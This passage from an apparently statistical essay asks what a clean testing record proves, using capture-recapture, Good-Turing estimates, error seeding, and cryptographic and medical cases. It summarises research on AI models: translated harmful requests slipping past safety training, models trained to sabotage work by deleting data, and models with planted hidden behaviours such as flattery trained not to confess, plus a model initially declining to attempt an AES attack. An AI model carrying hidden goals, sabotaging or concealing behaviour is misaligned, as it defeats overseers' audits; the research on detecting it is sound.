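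The effect is modest, and it roughly halved with stronger methods of measuring meaning. Groups of five models chosen to be structurally different gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from groups of equally capable models. The results also suggest that picking models from different companies, or models that express different opinions, is a poor way to get independent checks. All of these studies used questions with known answers, and models that make the same errors on such questions may not overlap as much when they search for failures in another system.

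### A clean record in English

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, looked for failures that testers miss because they work in the same language. Gaikwad took 75 requests from HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests written in English, and machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad sent the English and translated versions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights anyone can download. Another program labelled each reply as safe or unsafe.

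None of the 75 English replies was unsafe. In the other languages, 35 of 375 (9.3%) were, with five to eight in each language. If the true rates were equal, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance would be 0.0013. Two thirds of the unsafe replies came from the third of the requests that included background text.

Any number of testers could have repeated the English test without finding these failures. The English result was good evidence about these kinds of request in English but no evidence about the other five languages.

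There are several reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. Gaikwad tested only one small model, and no speaker of the languages checked the translations or the labels. The program that labelled the replies may have been less accurate outside English. The statistical test treats the 375 replies as independent, but they came from only 75 requests, and a request that works in Hindi may be more likely to work in Bengali. Gaikwad also left out 25 requests about copyright, on which the model did worse in English because it would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. It is fair to leave these out of a test of safety training, but the clean English record therefore covers only some kinds of harm.

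Gaikwad concludes more broadly that automated attackers can't notice a kind of harm missing from their list, and that closing the gap takes people who know the places where the model is used. The experiment gives only limited support for this. It used the developers' own list of harms and found the failures in about two hours with a laptop and a translation program, without help from anyone who spoke the languages. It shows that testing in one language misses failures that occur in others. It can't show whether the list also omits harms that only a Yoruba speaker would think of, because translating a list doesn't reveal what is missing from it.

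### From similar searchers to hidden failures

People sometimes argue from similarity alone that testers with the same training share a blind spot, and that there must therefore be failures none of them has found.

Similarity alone doesn't show that searchers have missed any failures. Similar searchers have roughly the same chance of detecting any given failure, so whatever one can't see, the others can't see either. But this doesn't show how much any of them misses, since two copies of a perfect searcher would have no blind spot. Even if similar searchers do share a blind spot, it may contain no actual failures, just as a driver's blind spot may contain no car.

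Suppose a hospital starts with a 50% chance that its program has a failure, and many similar pharmacists then search and find nothing. If they can't detect one in ten possible failures, the chance of a failure drops to about 9%. If the hospital then learns that the pharmacists are more alike than it thought and can't detect half of all possible failures, the chance rises to 33%. Even if they couldn't detect any failures, the chance would only return to 50%, because their similarity is an undercutting defeater, which weakens the evidence from their search but isn't evidence of a failure. If the hospital had started with a 2% chance of a failure, the chance would be only about 1% after the search, even if the pharmacists couldn't detect half of all possible failures.

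Anyone who argues that the blind spot contains real failures needs evidence beyond the existence of the blind spot. The best evidence is an actual discovery there, such as the 35 unsafe replies. Failures that a different kind of searcher found in similar programs also help, because they raise the prior probability that this program has some.

Similarity between builders and testers is a more general reason for concern. Knight and Leveson cite a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing of eight programs was unlikely to find the faults that made the programs fail together. They suggest that people who devise tests naturally make the same mistakes as programmers.

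As faults are found and repaired, a growing share of those that remain are ones the searchers can't see. Suppose a program starts with 100 faults, ten of them invisible to people like its developers, who have an 8/9 chance of finding each of the others in each round of searching. After one round of searching and repair, about 20 faults remain and half are invisible. After a second round, about 11 remain and 90% are invisible. So if a program still has failures after many rounds of testing by similar people, they are probably ones that such people can't see. But the calculation assumes that the program has invisible faults, so it can't prove that any exist.

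### Whether varied evidence always supports more

Scientists and philosophers have long thought that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a claim more strongly than repeated evidence of one kind. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann challenged this in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), using a model in which an instrument may be unreliable.

Suppose an automatic checker has a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it passes every sound program and rejects every faulty one. Otherwise it decides at random, with a 20% chance of passing any program. Two passes from the same checker favour "sound" over "faulty" by a factor of 7.25, while one pass from each of two separate checkers favours it by a factor of only 5.1.

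Using the same checker twice does better here because two passes suggest that the checker is reliable, which makes both of its reports count for more. An unreliable checker, which passes programs at random, would pass a program twice only 4% of the time. If r is the chance that a checker is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one passes a program, repeating the same checker is better whenever r/(1 − r) is less than 1 − 2a.

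François Claveau replied in 2013 that unreliable sources are often biased in one direction rather than random. If an unreliable checker either passes everything or rejects everything, running it twice adds nothing to running it once. With the same numbers, two passes from one checker then favour "sound" by a factor of only 2.25, while passes from two separate checkers still favour it by 5.1. This restores the traditional view for comparisons between fully independent and completely dependent sources. But Claveau found that the view can still fail in intermediate cases, where more independence doesn't always bring more support. For example, two checkers from one supplier might be either both reliable or both unreliable, with separate biases if unreliable. Two passes from them again favour "sound" by 7.25, because separately biased checkers would seldom both pass the program.

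The dispute is simple to settle for searches that never raise a false alarm, because only the chance of a miss matters. The better pair of searchers is the one with the lower probability that both miss a failure, which the covariance formula gives. A searcher with a blind spot resembles Claveau's biased source, because it returns the same clean result however often it repeats the search. Two equally good searchers of different kinds will therefore provide at least as much evidence as two of the same kind.

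False alarms make the exceptions possible. In Bovens and Hartmann's example, an unreliable checker rejects 80% of programs, so a pass is unusual enough to be evidence about whether the checker is reliable. A hospital doesn't get this evidence from a lack of alarms if its broken tools rarely raise any.

### When everyone agrees

Lachlan Gunn and colleagues show in *Too good to be true* (2016) that unanimous evidence can become less convincing as more of it arrives. They cite a rule in ancient Jewish law that a court could not convict a defendant of a capital crime if every judge voted for guilt. Another of their examples is a police line-up. Witnesses often fail to recognise a stranger, so if many of them all pick the same person, this suggests that something about the line-up led them to that choice. Gunn and colleagues calculated that if even 1% of line-ups are biased in this way, confidence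 in the suspect's guilt starts to fall after about three unanimous identifications.

The same thing can happen to a clean record, but only if honest searchers sometimes raise false alarms. Suppose expert reviewers who read a program carefully object to 80% of faulty programs and 20% of sound ones. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance the whole group approved the program without reading it. The table shows how many times more likely unanimous approval is if the program is sound than if it is faulty.

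| Reviewers, all approving | Factor favouring "sound" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 36 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 20 | 2.1 |
| 30 | 1.1 |

Four approvals are strong evidence that the program is sound, but 30 are almost no evidence. Even if the program were sound, 30 careful reviewers would all approve it only about one time in 800, so it is far more likely that nobody read it.

If careful reviewers never objected to a sound program, further approvals could not weaken the evidence, and the factor would rise towards 100 without falling back. So before a hospital worries about unanimity, it should find out how often its reviewers object to programs that turn out to be sound. If they usually object to something but 20 of them raise no objections this time, the hospital should check whether they read the program's file.

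## Estimating how many failures a search missed

Suppose two pharmacists separately search the hospital's dosing program for failures. One finds 30 and the other finds 28. 24 failures are on both lists, so together they found 34. The hospital can repair those, but it also wants to know how many failures both pharmacists missed.

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many failures a search missed. Software engineers have used it since 1992, when Stephen Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's list of defects as a catch.

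### Overlap between two lists

The second pharmacist found 24 of the first one's 30 failures, or 80%. If the second pharmacist also found 80% of all the failures in the program, then the 28 on the second list are 80% of the total, and the total is 35:

estimated total = first list × second list / overlap = 30 × 28 / 24 = 35

Only one failure seems to remain, but the estimate leaves out any failures that neither pharmacist could find. Suppose the program has another 40 of these, involving pairs of medicines that no pharmacist would think of entering. The two lists and their overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 35, although the program would have 75 failures.

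The detectability model for similar searchers gives the size of this error. If t is the chance that a searcher finds a given failure, then with many failures the estimate settles near

true total × (mean t)^2 / [(mean t)^2 + variance of t]

This estimate is too low unless every failure is equally easy to find. If one failure in ten is invisible and the rest are equally easy to find, the estimate is 90% of the true total. The size of the error depends on the variance in how easy failures are to find if the two searchers are alike, but on the covariance between how easy they are for each searcher if the two are different. A pharmacist and a programmer may therefore give a much better estimate than two pharmacists.

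The estimate can also be too high. If one pharmacist searches mainly adult doses and the other mainly children's, their lists will hardly overlap, and the formula will imply that they missed many failures. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to count citations by extracting them both by label and by name. An author who cites something by label has no need to cite it by name as well, and only 21.4% of the citations found by label were also found by name. This small overlap made it seem that most citations were missing. False reports inflate the estimate too, because the other searcher won't confirm them. If the first list is complete and a fifth of the second is wrong, the estimate is 25% too high.

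A small overlap between the failures that different searchers find is good evidence that failures remain, as long as the searchers didn't divide up the work and their reports are correct. A large overlap shows only that few failures remain of the kinds these searchers can find.

### Why more searches don't fix the total

With six searchers instead of two, the hospital would also learn how many failures were found by one searcher, by two, and so on up to six. In general, it can't use these counts to work out how much detectability varies and correct the estimate. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that populations of very different sizes can produce essentially the same data, so the hospital couldn't tell them apart even with a very large sample.

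Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives an example in which six rounds of trapping catch 100 different animals. In one population, the chance of catching a given animal in a given round is spread evenly between about 1% and 76%. Another population has three groups of animals, with chances of 16%, 45% and 69%. The expected numbers of animals caught once, twice and so on are exactly the same for both populations. But the traps would have missed about 22 animals in the first population and about 15 in the second.

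Every animal in this example has at least a 5% chance of being caught at some point, so the difficulty arises even when every animal can be caught. The gap between the estimates can also be wider. With five rounds and 100 animals caught, two standard assumptions about how detectability varies predict almost identical data, but one implies 83 missed animals and the other 156.

This happens because six rounds of trapping provide very little information about how p, the chance of being caught in one round, varies among animals. The data depend on p only through the averages of p, p^2 and so on up to p^6, and they determine those averages only up to a common multiplier. Many distributions of p fit the data equally well but differ in how many animals have p near zero, and most of the missed animals are in that group.

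An analyst can get a single answer by assuming that detectability follows a particular family of curves. Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied to Link with a general criterion for when such an assumption is enough. This helps an analyst who has reasons to choose a particular family, but the data don't supply those reasons. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, used a different form of the likelihood and found that their estimates of the undetected share converge to a lower bound. So repeated searches can show that at least a certain number of failures remain, but a claim that none remain needs an upper limit, which the searches alone can't provide.

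### Six conditions for trusting the overlap

Capture-recapture can still work when the sources differ in the right way. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested it on AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as changing a customer's record. Agents' logs often have gaps, and the overlap between several logs might be used to estimate how many actions none of them recorded.

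In the main experiment, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions with 316 to 353 actions per run. Two logs reached the auditor through relays, which Theodoro shut down together for 15 to 45 seconds. The auditor's third source was the final state of the system, which shows what an action did unless a later action undid it. A separate ledger recorded the true number of actions.

The estimate was typically within about four actions of the truth, and its 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, many apparently because the laptop had gone to sleep or was low on battery. Counting those as misses lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. With only the two relayed logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. Both logs had lost the same stretch of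 time, so their remaining entries matched closely.

From this experiment and four earlier ones, Theodoro drew six conditions for using the method:

1. No trusted counter numbers every action. If one does, the auditor can simply read it.
2. The auditor can tell exactly which records in different logs describe the same action.
3. Whatever route an action takes, at least two logs record it individually, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
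4. One source is of a different kind from the others.
5. The actions that the similar logs both lose are as visible to that different source as the rest.
6. The margin of error allows for logs losing records in blocks.

Auditors can't tell from the estimate whether these conditions hold, so they have to examine how the system is designed. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose about a fifth more of the actions that the final state couldn't show. The share of intervals containing the true number fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened.

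The fifth condition is especially hard to meet in a search for failures. The hospital can bring in a programmer as a different kind of searcher, but the failures that both pharmacists missed must also be as easy for the programmer to find as the ones the pharmacists found. The hospital can't check this for failures that nobody has found.

### Failures that turn up only once

Another method uses how often each failure has appeared. Suppose doctors report 200 wrong doses, which programmers trace to 30 different failures, and 12 of those failures appear in only one report each. The chance that the next report will reveal a new failure is then about 12/200, or 6%.

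To see why, set each report aside in turn and ask whether its failure appears in any of the other 199. For 12 reports it doesn't. So 6% of the reports were news, given the others, and the next one should be news about as often. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised this estimate during the Second World War while they were breaking German naval ciphers, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. If s is the number of failures seen exactly once in n reports, then

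estimated chance that the next report reveals a new failure = s/n

On average, s/n equals the chance that the nth report shows a new failure. That chance falls slightly with each report, so s/n is on average a little too high as an estimate for the next one.

The 6% could come from one common failure that hasn't appeared yet or from a thousand rare ones, so the Good-Turing estimate doesn't show how many failures remain. It also assumes that reports are independent draws from the same source, which makes it unsuitable for most red-teaming. A red team that finds a weakness may exploit it repeatedly, so that few failures appear only once, or may move straight on to something else, so that nearly all of them do. Similarly, Anthropic has warned readers about frequencies from its own audits of AI models because the search deliberately targeted interesting failures.

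Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the estimate to beta tests, in which volunteers use a program before its general release. They recommend that developers keep testing until s/n falls below the risk they are willing to accept. They call s/n a conservative upper bound, but it is one only on average. They simulated a program with 20 equally common defects, where every report reveals one of them:

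| Reports | Average estimate | Average true chance of a new defect | Runs in which the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 reports, the supposed upper bound was below the true value in almost half the runs. With 100 reports, it held in 89% of runs, but mainly because testers had found all 20 defects in about that many, and no estimate can be too low when the true chance is zero. If even one defect remained, the true chance was at least 5%. The estimate could reach 5% only if at least five other defects had appeared exactly once, which hardly ever happens with 100 reports. So the bound was too low in nearly every run where a defect remained. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas mention that mathematicians have worked out ways to allow for this sampling error, and a developer deciding whether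 to release a program should use them.

They also argue that the bound covers defects hidden behind other defects, because no more users can reach a hidden defect than reach the one hiding it. This is true of the program as it stands, which is all they claim. But developers usually repair what a beta test finds before releasing the program. Suppose all 100 testers report the same crash on the sign-in screen. No defect has appeared only once, so the bound is zero. Once developers fix the crash, users can reach the rest of the program, which nobody has tested.

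The data also have to include how often users run into each defect. Public bug trackers often list a defect once, however many people it affected, which makes common defects look rare. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore recommend automatic crash reports.

### When the search found nothing

Both methods estimate missed failures from the failures found, so neither is informative when none are found. If both pharmacists find nothing, the overlap formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. A common correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman adds one to each number and subtracts one at the end, giving 1 × 1 / 1 − 1 = 0. The result is the same whether the pharmacists searched for a month or did not search at all. The Good-Turing estimate is also zero, whether there were ten clean trials or ten million.

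Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, gets around this for fuzzing, which tests software by running it on many automatically generated inputs. Böhme counts the different paths that the inputs take through the code, rather than the failures. Any new kind of crash would count as a new path, so the chance that the next input causes a new kind of crash can't exceed the chance that it takes a new path.

In Böhme's example, a fuzzer ran for a week on a widely used library for reading images without causing a crash. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, and after 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million.

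If the inputs had been independent draws from a fixed source, the rule of three would have given a much tighter limit on the crash rate without counting paths. After 63.6 million inputs with no crash, that limit would be about 1 in 21 million. Counting paths is more useful for showing whether the fuzzer is still discovering new behaviour. After a week, it had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths, so running it longer would probably have achieved little.

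This fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, rather than drawing them from a fixed source, so its chance of finding a particular bug can rise as it runs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimators substantially understate the risk for fuzzers that adapt this way. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing far too early.

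For fuzzers that don't adapt, the estimate tends to be too high instead. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, consider an imaginary program in which, after 99 test runs, four pieces of code have been reached by only one run. The hundredth run enters a long, unexplored branch, which raises the number of such pieces to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an estimated probability of 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. They suggest counting the runs that reached these pieces instead of the pieces themselves, which gives 3 out of 100. On eight real programs, this reduced the median error to a fifth of its previous value.

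Böhme argues that testing can in this way show, with a certain likelihood, that bugs are absent. But this likelihood is a failure rate on the fuzzer's own inputs, not the failure rate in ordinary use or the probability that the software has no bugs.

### Planting failures

The hospital could also plant failures in a copy of the program and see how many the pharmacist finds. Programmers call this error seeding. If the pharmacist finds 40 of 50 planted failures, the estimated detection probability is 80%. If the same search also finds 20 failures that nobody planted, these are presumably about 80% of the program's original failures, so there should be about 25 in all, with about five still to find.

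Planting failures also works on a record with no natural ones. If the pharmacist catches 40 of the 50 planted failures and nothing else, that result is 5 times as likely if the record has no natural failures as if it has one, assuming a natural failure is as easy to find as a planted one.

A perfect score leaves some doubt as well. Someone who finds all 20 planted failures could still have a detection probability as low as 86%, by the same 95% standard as the rule of three, so the factor favouring "none" could be as low as 7. To establish a factor of at least 100 by that standard, the hospital would have to plant 299 failures and the pharmacist would have to find them all. A single planted failure is enough to reveal that the comparison tool is switched off, but measuring how good a search is takes many more.

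Planted faults are also useful for comparing searches. *CascadeLedger* (2026) tests an automated checker for systems that combine several language models. The checker caught 67% of the planted faults when it examined the record of a single run, 98% when it reran parts of each task after changing some hidden information, and 99.8% when it did so more thoroughly.

The method's weakness is that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, especially if the person planting them thinks like the pharmacist. Suppose the pharmacist finds 80% of the planted failures but only 40% of the natural ones. The 20 natural failures on the list are then 40% of 50, so 30 remain rather than the estimated five. The hospital could instead use real failures from an old version of the program, but these may also be easier to find than average, because somebody has already found them.

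### AI models with planted flaws

AI researchers have started building the positive controls that Kaur calls for. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* raised the question of whether the company's audits catch everything. One way to investigate this is an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In an earlier auditing game, three of four human teams found the model's hidden goal.

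People can't replay the hidden-goal game once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings succeeded 42% of the time. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review its output. Anthropic cautioned that it had used the game while developing the agents, which may have inflated their results, and that planted behaviours may not be typical of real ones.

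In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic gives its models before release. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, but didn't train them to hide the sabotage, and added two harmless models for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results and identified all five correctly.

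Including harmless models makes this a better test, because otherwise an auditor could get a perfect score by accusing every model. But three catches out of three are too few on their own to establish a high detection probability. An auditor with only a 37% chance of catching each saboteur would still catch all three 5% of the time. At that detection rate, a clean audit would favour "not an overt saboteur" by a factor of only about 1.6. The auditor also knew that some of the models might be saboteurs, and may have looked harder than in a routine audit.

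The automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It had usually flagged the other two's sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. A hospital that read only the agent's summary would have wrongly concluded that those two had clean records.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of positive controls to find out what makes flaws hard to detect. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in 56 models. For each behaviour, they trained some models on documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small model from 2025), investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted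 as a success if any of the auditor's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. Ordinary conversation was enough to expose constant flattery, but the auditor rarely noticed through conversation alone that the model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. When the auditor used a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

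The auditor's success also depended on how the researchers had planted a behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, even though the 14 behaviours were the same. If such an auditor never raised false alarms, then in the easiest case a clean result would be about twice as likely from a model without such a behaviour as from a model with one. In the hardest case it would be about 1.3 times as likely. The false-alarm rate is unknown, because every model in the set has a planted behaviour and the auditor always has to guess.

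Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditors on many kinds of planted flaw, because nobody knows which kind most resembles the flaws of future models. They also point out that the narrow training used to plant flaws changes a small and recognisable part of a model, which may make these flaws easier to find than ones that develop gradually in ordinary training. If so, even the 22.2% may be too high for natural flaws.

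## What new kinds of searcher found in things that had passed

Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, so they can make a search look better than it is. Another check is to look at things that passed years of searching and later turned out to have had a failure all along. Cryptography has many such cases because people keep attacking the same systems for decades.

### Cash machines

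Banks' cash machines relied on encryption to check each customer's PIN, and equipment makers assumed that criminals trying to break it would have the skills of a government intelligence agency. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Ross Anderson found that thieves had hardly ever needed such skills. He was advising hundreds of customers who were suing British banks and building societies, and had interviewed former bank staff and criminals and studied victims' statements.

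Most of the frauds exploited mistakes in how banks had set up or managed their systems. Staff stole cards and PINs. Some banks issued PINs that were much easier to guess than four random digits. One bank created a secret key on a contractor's laptop, which recorded it. Anderson also described subtler attacks of the kind the equipment makers had designed against. Only two of those had caused losses, and both could equally count as setup mistakes.

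More codebreaking would not have exposed these failures. Another ten years of failing to break the cipher would have been good evidence that the cipher was strong, but it would not have tested the staff who handled the cards.

The banks also misread the evidence they had. They argued that a computer fault would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country. Since most occurred near the customer's home or workplace, the banks blamed careless customers. But theft by staff at the local branch produces the same pattern, and the banks had left out that explanation.

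Their failure counts were no better. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day, or one in 1.5 million. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the figure rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Anderson guessed that the true rate was one in 10,000, because branch staff turned away customers who complained and many people never notice a single wrong debit. At that rate, about a quarter of people who use a machine every week for 50 years would have a problem.

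Losses can also stay low because nobody capable has tried to cause them. Anderson notes that in many countries organised crime ignored cash machines for years, and that the effect was dramatic once it took an interest.

### Attacks on the device

In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover a secret key by timing how long a device took to use it. The next year, Dan Boneh and colleagues showed that an attacker could break a system by causing errors in its hardware. Someone who studies only a cipher's mathematics can't find either weakness, however long they look, because the mathematics doesn't include the time a calculation takes or the chance that a chip makes a mistake.

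Both papers appeared at cryptography's main conferences, and Boneh was a cryptographer, so Gaikwad is only partly right that these attacks came from people outside the field who knew about things cryptographers had ruled out of scope. These searchers differed from earlier ones mainly in treating a cipher as a physical device. Searchers inside a field can therefore sometimes find what their colleagues have missed if they change what they examine.

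### HAWK

In 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked for more digital signature schemes that could withstand quantum computers. Browsers use digital signatures to check that a website is genuine. One candidate, HAWK, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years before Anthropic published an attack on it in July 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack with about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, the regular grids of points on which HAWK is based.

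The expected number of operations needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to attack. But HAWK's keys would have to be twice as long to give the security its designers intended. This removed much of its appeal, and the designers withdrew it.

More of the same kind of search would probably have found this weakness eventually. Mathematicians had already proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not settled whether the lattice had one that could be found efficiently. The model reviewed the literature, worked on this question and found one. It searched where experts already knew to look, but faster or more persistently. Even so, of the two copies of the model that investigated the idea, the first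 dismissed it as infeasible and the second worked out how to use it.

Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, argues that the evaluation process worked because it exposed the weakness before anyone relied on HAWK. That is a fair defence of a process that was still running, but not of the two completed rounds, which had not found the weakness.

### A cipher too well studied to attack

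Anthropic also had the model look for attacks on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, which NIST adopted in 2001. At first the model made no serious attempt, writing that AES was "the most-studied block cipher in existence" and that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher repeatedly told it to look for new ideas, and within days it produced one. The resulting attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it works only on a weakened version of AES with seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. It is impractical even against that version, and full AES remains unbroken.

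The model had treated a long clean record as a reason not to search. People do this too, and the record then grows longer without becoming stronger evidence. If most good attackers gave up on a cipher after five years, the next 20 years without a break add little evidence that it is secure.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice system, and one describes a new attack on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption more efficient. NIST's main standards for resisting quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical earlier attacks essentially ignored this structure and treated structured lattices as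 if they were as hard to break as ordinary ones. Improving those attacks would not have shown whether the structure was a weakness.

The attack is nowhere near practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, saw the results before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that breaking the NIST standards this way would require a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The attack matters because it shows that scaling up the structured parts of these lattices would increase their security much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects others to improve the attack but doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards. NIST (2026) remained confident in its standards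 but urged cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections.

Experts drew different lessons from the same result. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote Anthropic as saying the result should "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, says the result should, if anything, give people confidence, because it shows that AI companies are examining the standards and "this is the best they found".

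Both can be right because they are about different claims. If a strong searcher attacks the standards and finds only an impractical method, that is evidence that nobody can break them at their present size. The same method is a counterexample to the broader claim that the structure gives no advantage to an attacker with a quantum computer. The strength of Valsorda's argument depends on how hard the companies tried to break the standards themselves.

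Five days later, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption now used online. The flaws are in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". According to the statement, they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's new standards.

This could be the most important case, but outsiders can learn little from it yet. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods, so nobody else can judge whether more of the old kind of search would have succeeded. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the discoveries as independent, which the capture-recapture method requires. But the companies have not said how much their findings overlap, so outsiders can't use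 that method to estimate how many such weaknesses remain.

### Old flaws in software

According to Anthropic, nearly all the software that Mythos Preview examined had security flaws that the model could discover and use in an attack. The software included several widely used encryption libraries, where the flaws were programmers' mistakes in implementing the algorithms, as in many of Anderson's cases. cryptonewz's *Anthropic's Mythos AI could have major implications for DeFi* (2026) lists the operating system OpenBSD, the video software FFmpeg and core parts of Linux among the programs with long-hidden flaws.

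Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old and the FFmpeg flaw was 16. The FFmpeg flaw was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without revealing it. If those runs had been independent random tests, the rule of three would show only that fewer than about one in 1.7 million such inputs triggers the flaw, and an attacker needs only one that does.

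A test can run a faulty line without making it fail. Suppose a line in the hospital's program divides by the patient's weight, and the program crashes if someone enters zero. A million tests with realistic weights would all run that line and miss the failure. More tests would help only if some of them entered zero. Someone who reads the code may quickly notice that nothing prevents a weight of zero. A model that reads code and reasons about it is a different kind of searcher from a program that generates inputs, much as the students who read the railway programs differed from those who tested them.

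### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated the devices mostly on light-skinned people. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with direct measurements from blood samples. They looked at readings of 92% to 96%, which seem fairly safe, and counted how often the true level was below 88%. At one hospital this happened in 11.7% of measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In a larger group of hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

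Calibrating the devices on more light-skinned volunteers would not have revealed this. Adding a few darker-skinned volunteers might not have either, if the manufacturers had looked only at the average. At the first hospital's rates, a study with 5% of its measurements from Black patients would have found an overall rate of 4.0%, barely higher than the rate for white patients alone.

The discovery came from comparing, by race, the results of blood samples that hospitals were already taking. It required no new instrument or greater skill. Gaikwad points out that researchers had documented the effect in 2005, 15 years before Sjoding's study, but that no fix followed. Doctors who trusted the devices during those years were relying on a clean record that published evidence had already contradicted.

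Gaikwad gives another medical example. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who might become pregnant out of most early drug trials. More trials on men could have made the evidence about men as precise as anyone liked, but they would still have missed any side effect that occurs only in women.

### How many records held up

All these cases attract attention because a clean record turned out to be wrong. Estimating how often clean records are wrong also requires counting the ones that held up, because ten overturned records would be alarming out of 20 but reassuring out of 10,000.

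In 2020, after more than two years of public review, NIST chose 15 designs for the third round of its first competition for quantum-resistant cryptography. By August 2022 researchers had broken or seriously weakened three of them (Rainbow, GeMSS and SIKE). SIKE had reached a fourth round before two mathematicians used a theorem from 1997 to show how to break it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. So one in five designs that had passed two rounds failed within about two years, and others may still fail later. With only 15 designs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%.

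Researchers can get a better count by fixing the list of targets before anyone attacks them, because they then also count every target that survives. The Hacker News (2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks released in July 2026. Five AI models broke 65% to 86% of its easier schemes, but only six to 12 of the full-strength ones.

Anthropic's account of its own attacks names seven systems on which Mythos Preview improved on earlier attacks, but it leaves out any on which the model made no progress, so it can't be used to work out a success rate. Of the seven, only HAWK lost a large part of its intended security. For AES and two other ciphers, the model attacked versions with fewer rounds, and for the other three systems its attacks were less than ten times better than the old ones. CIRG has asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort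 they spent on each. With that information, cryptographers could treat a failed attack as evidence instead of guessing at the detection probability.

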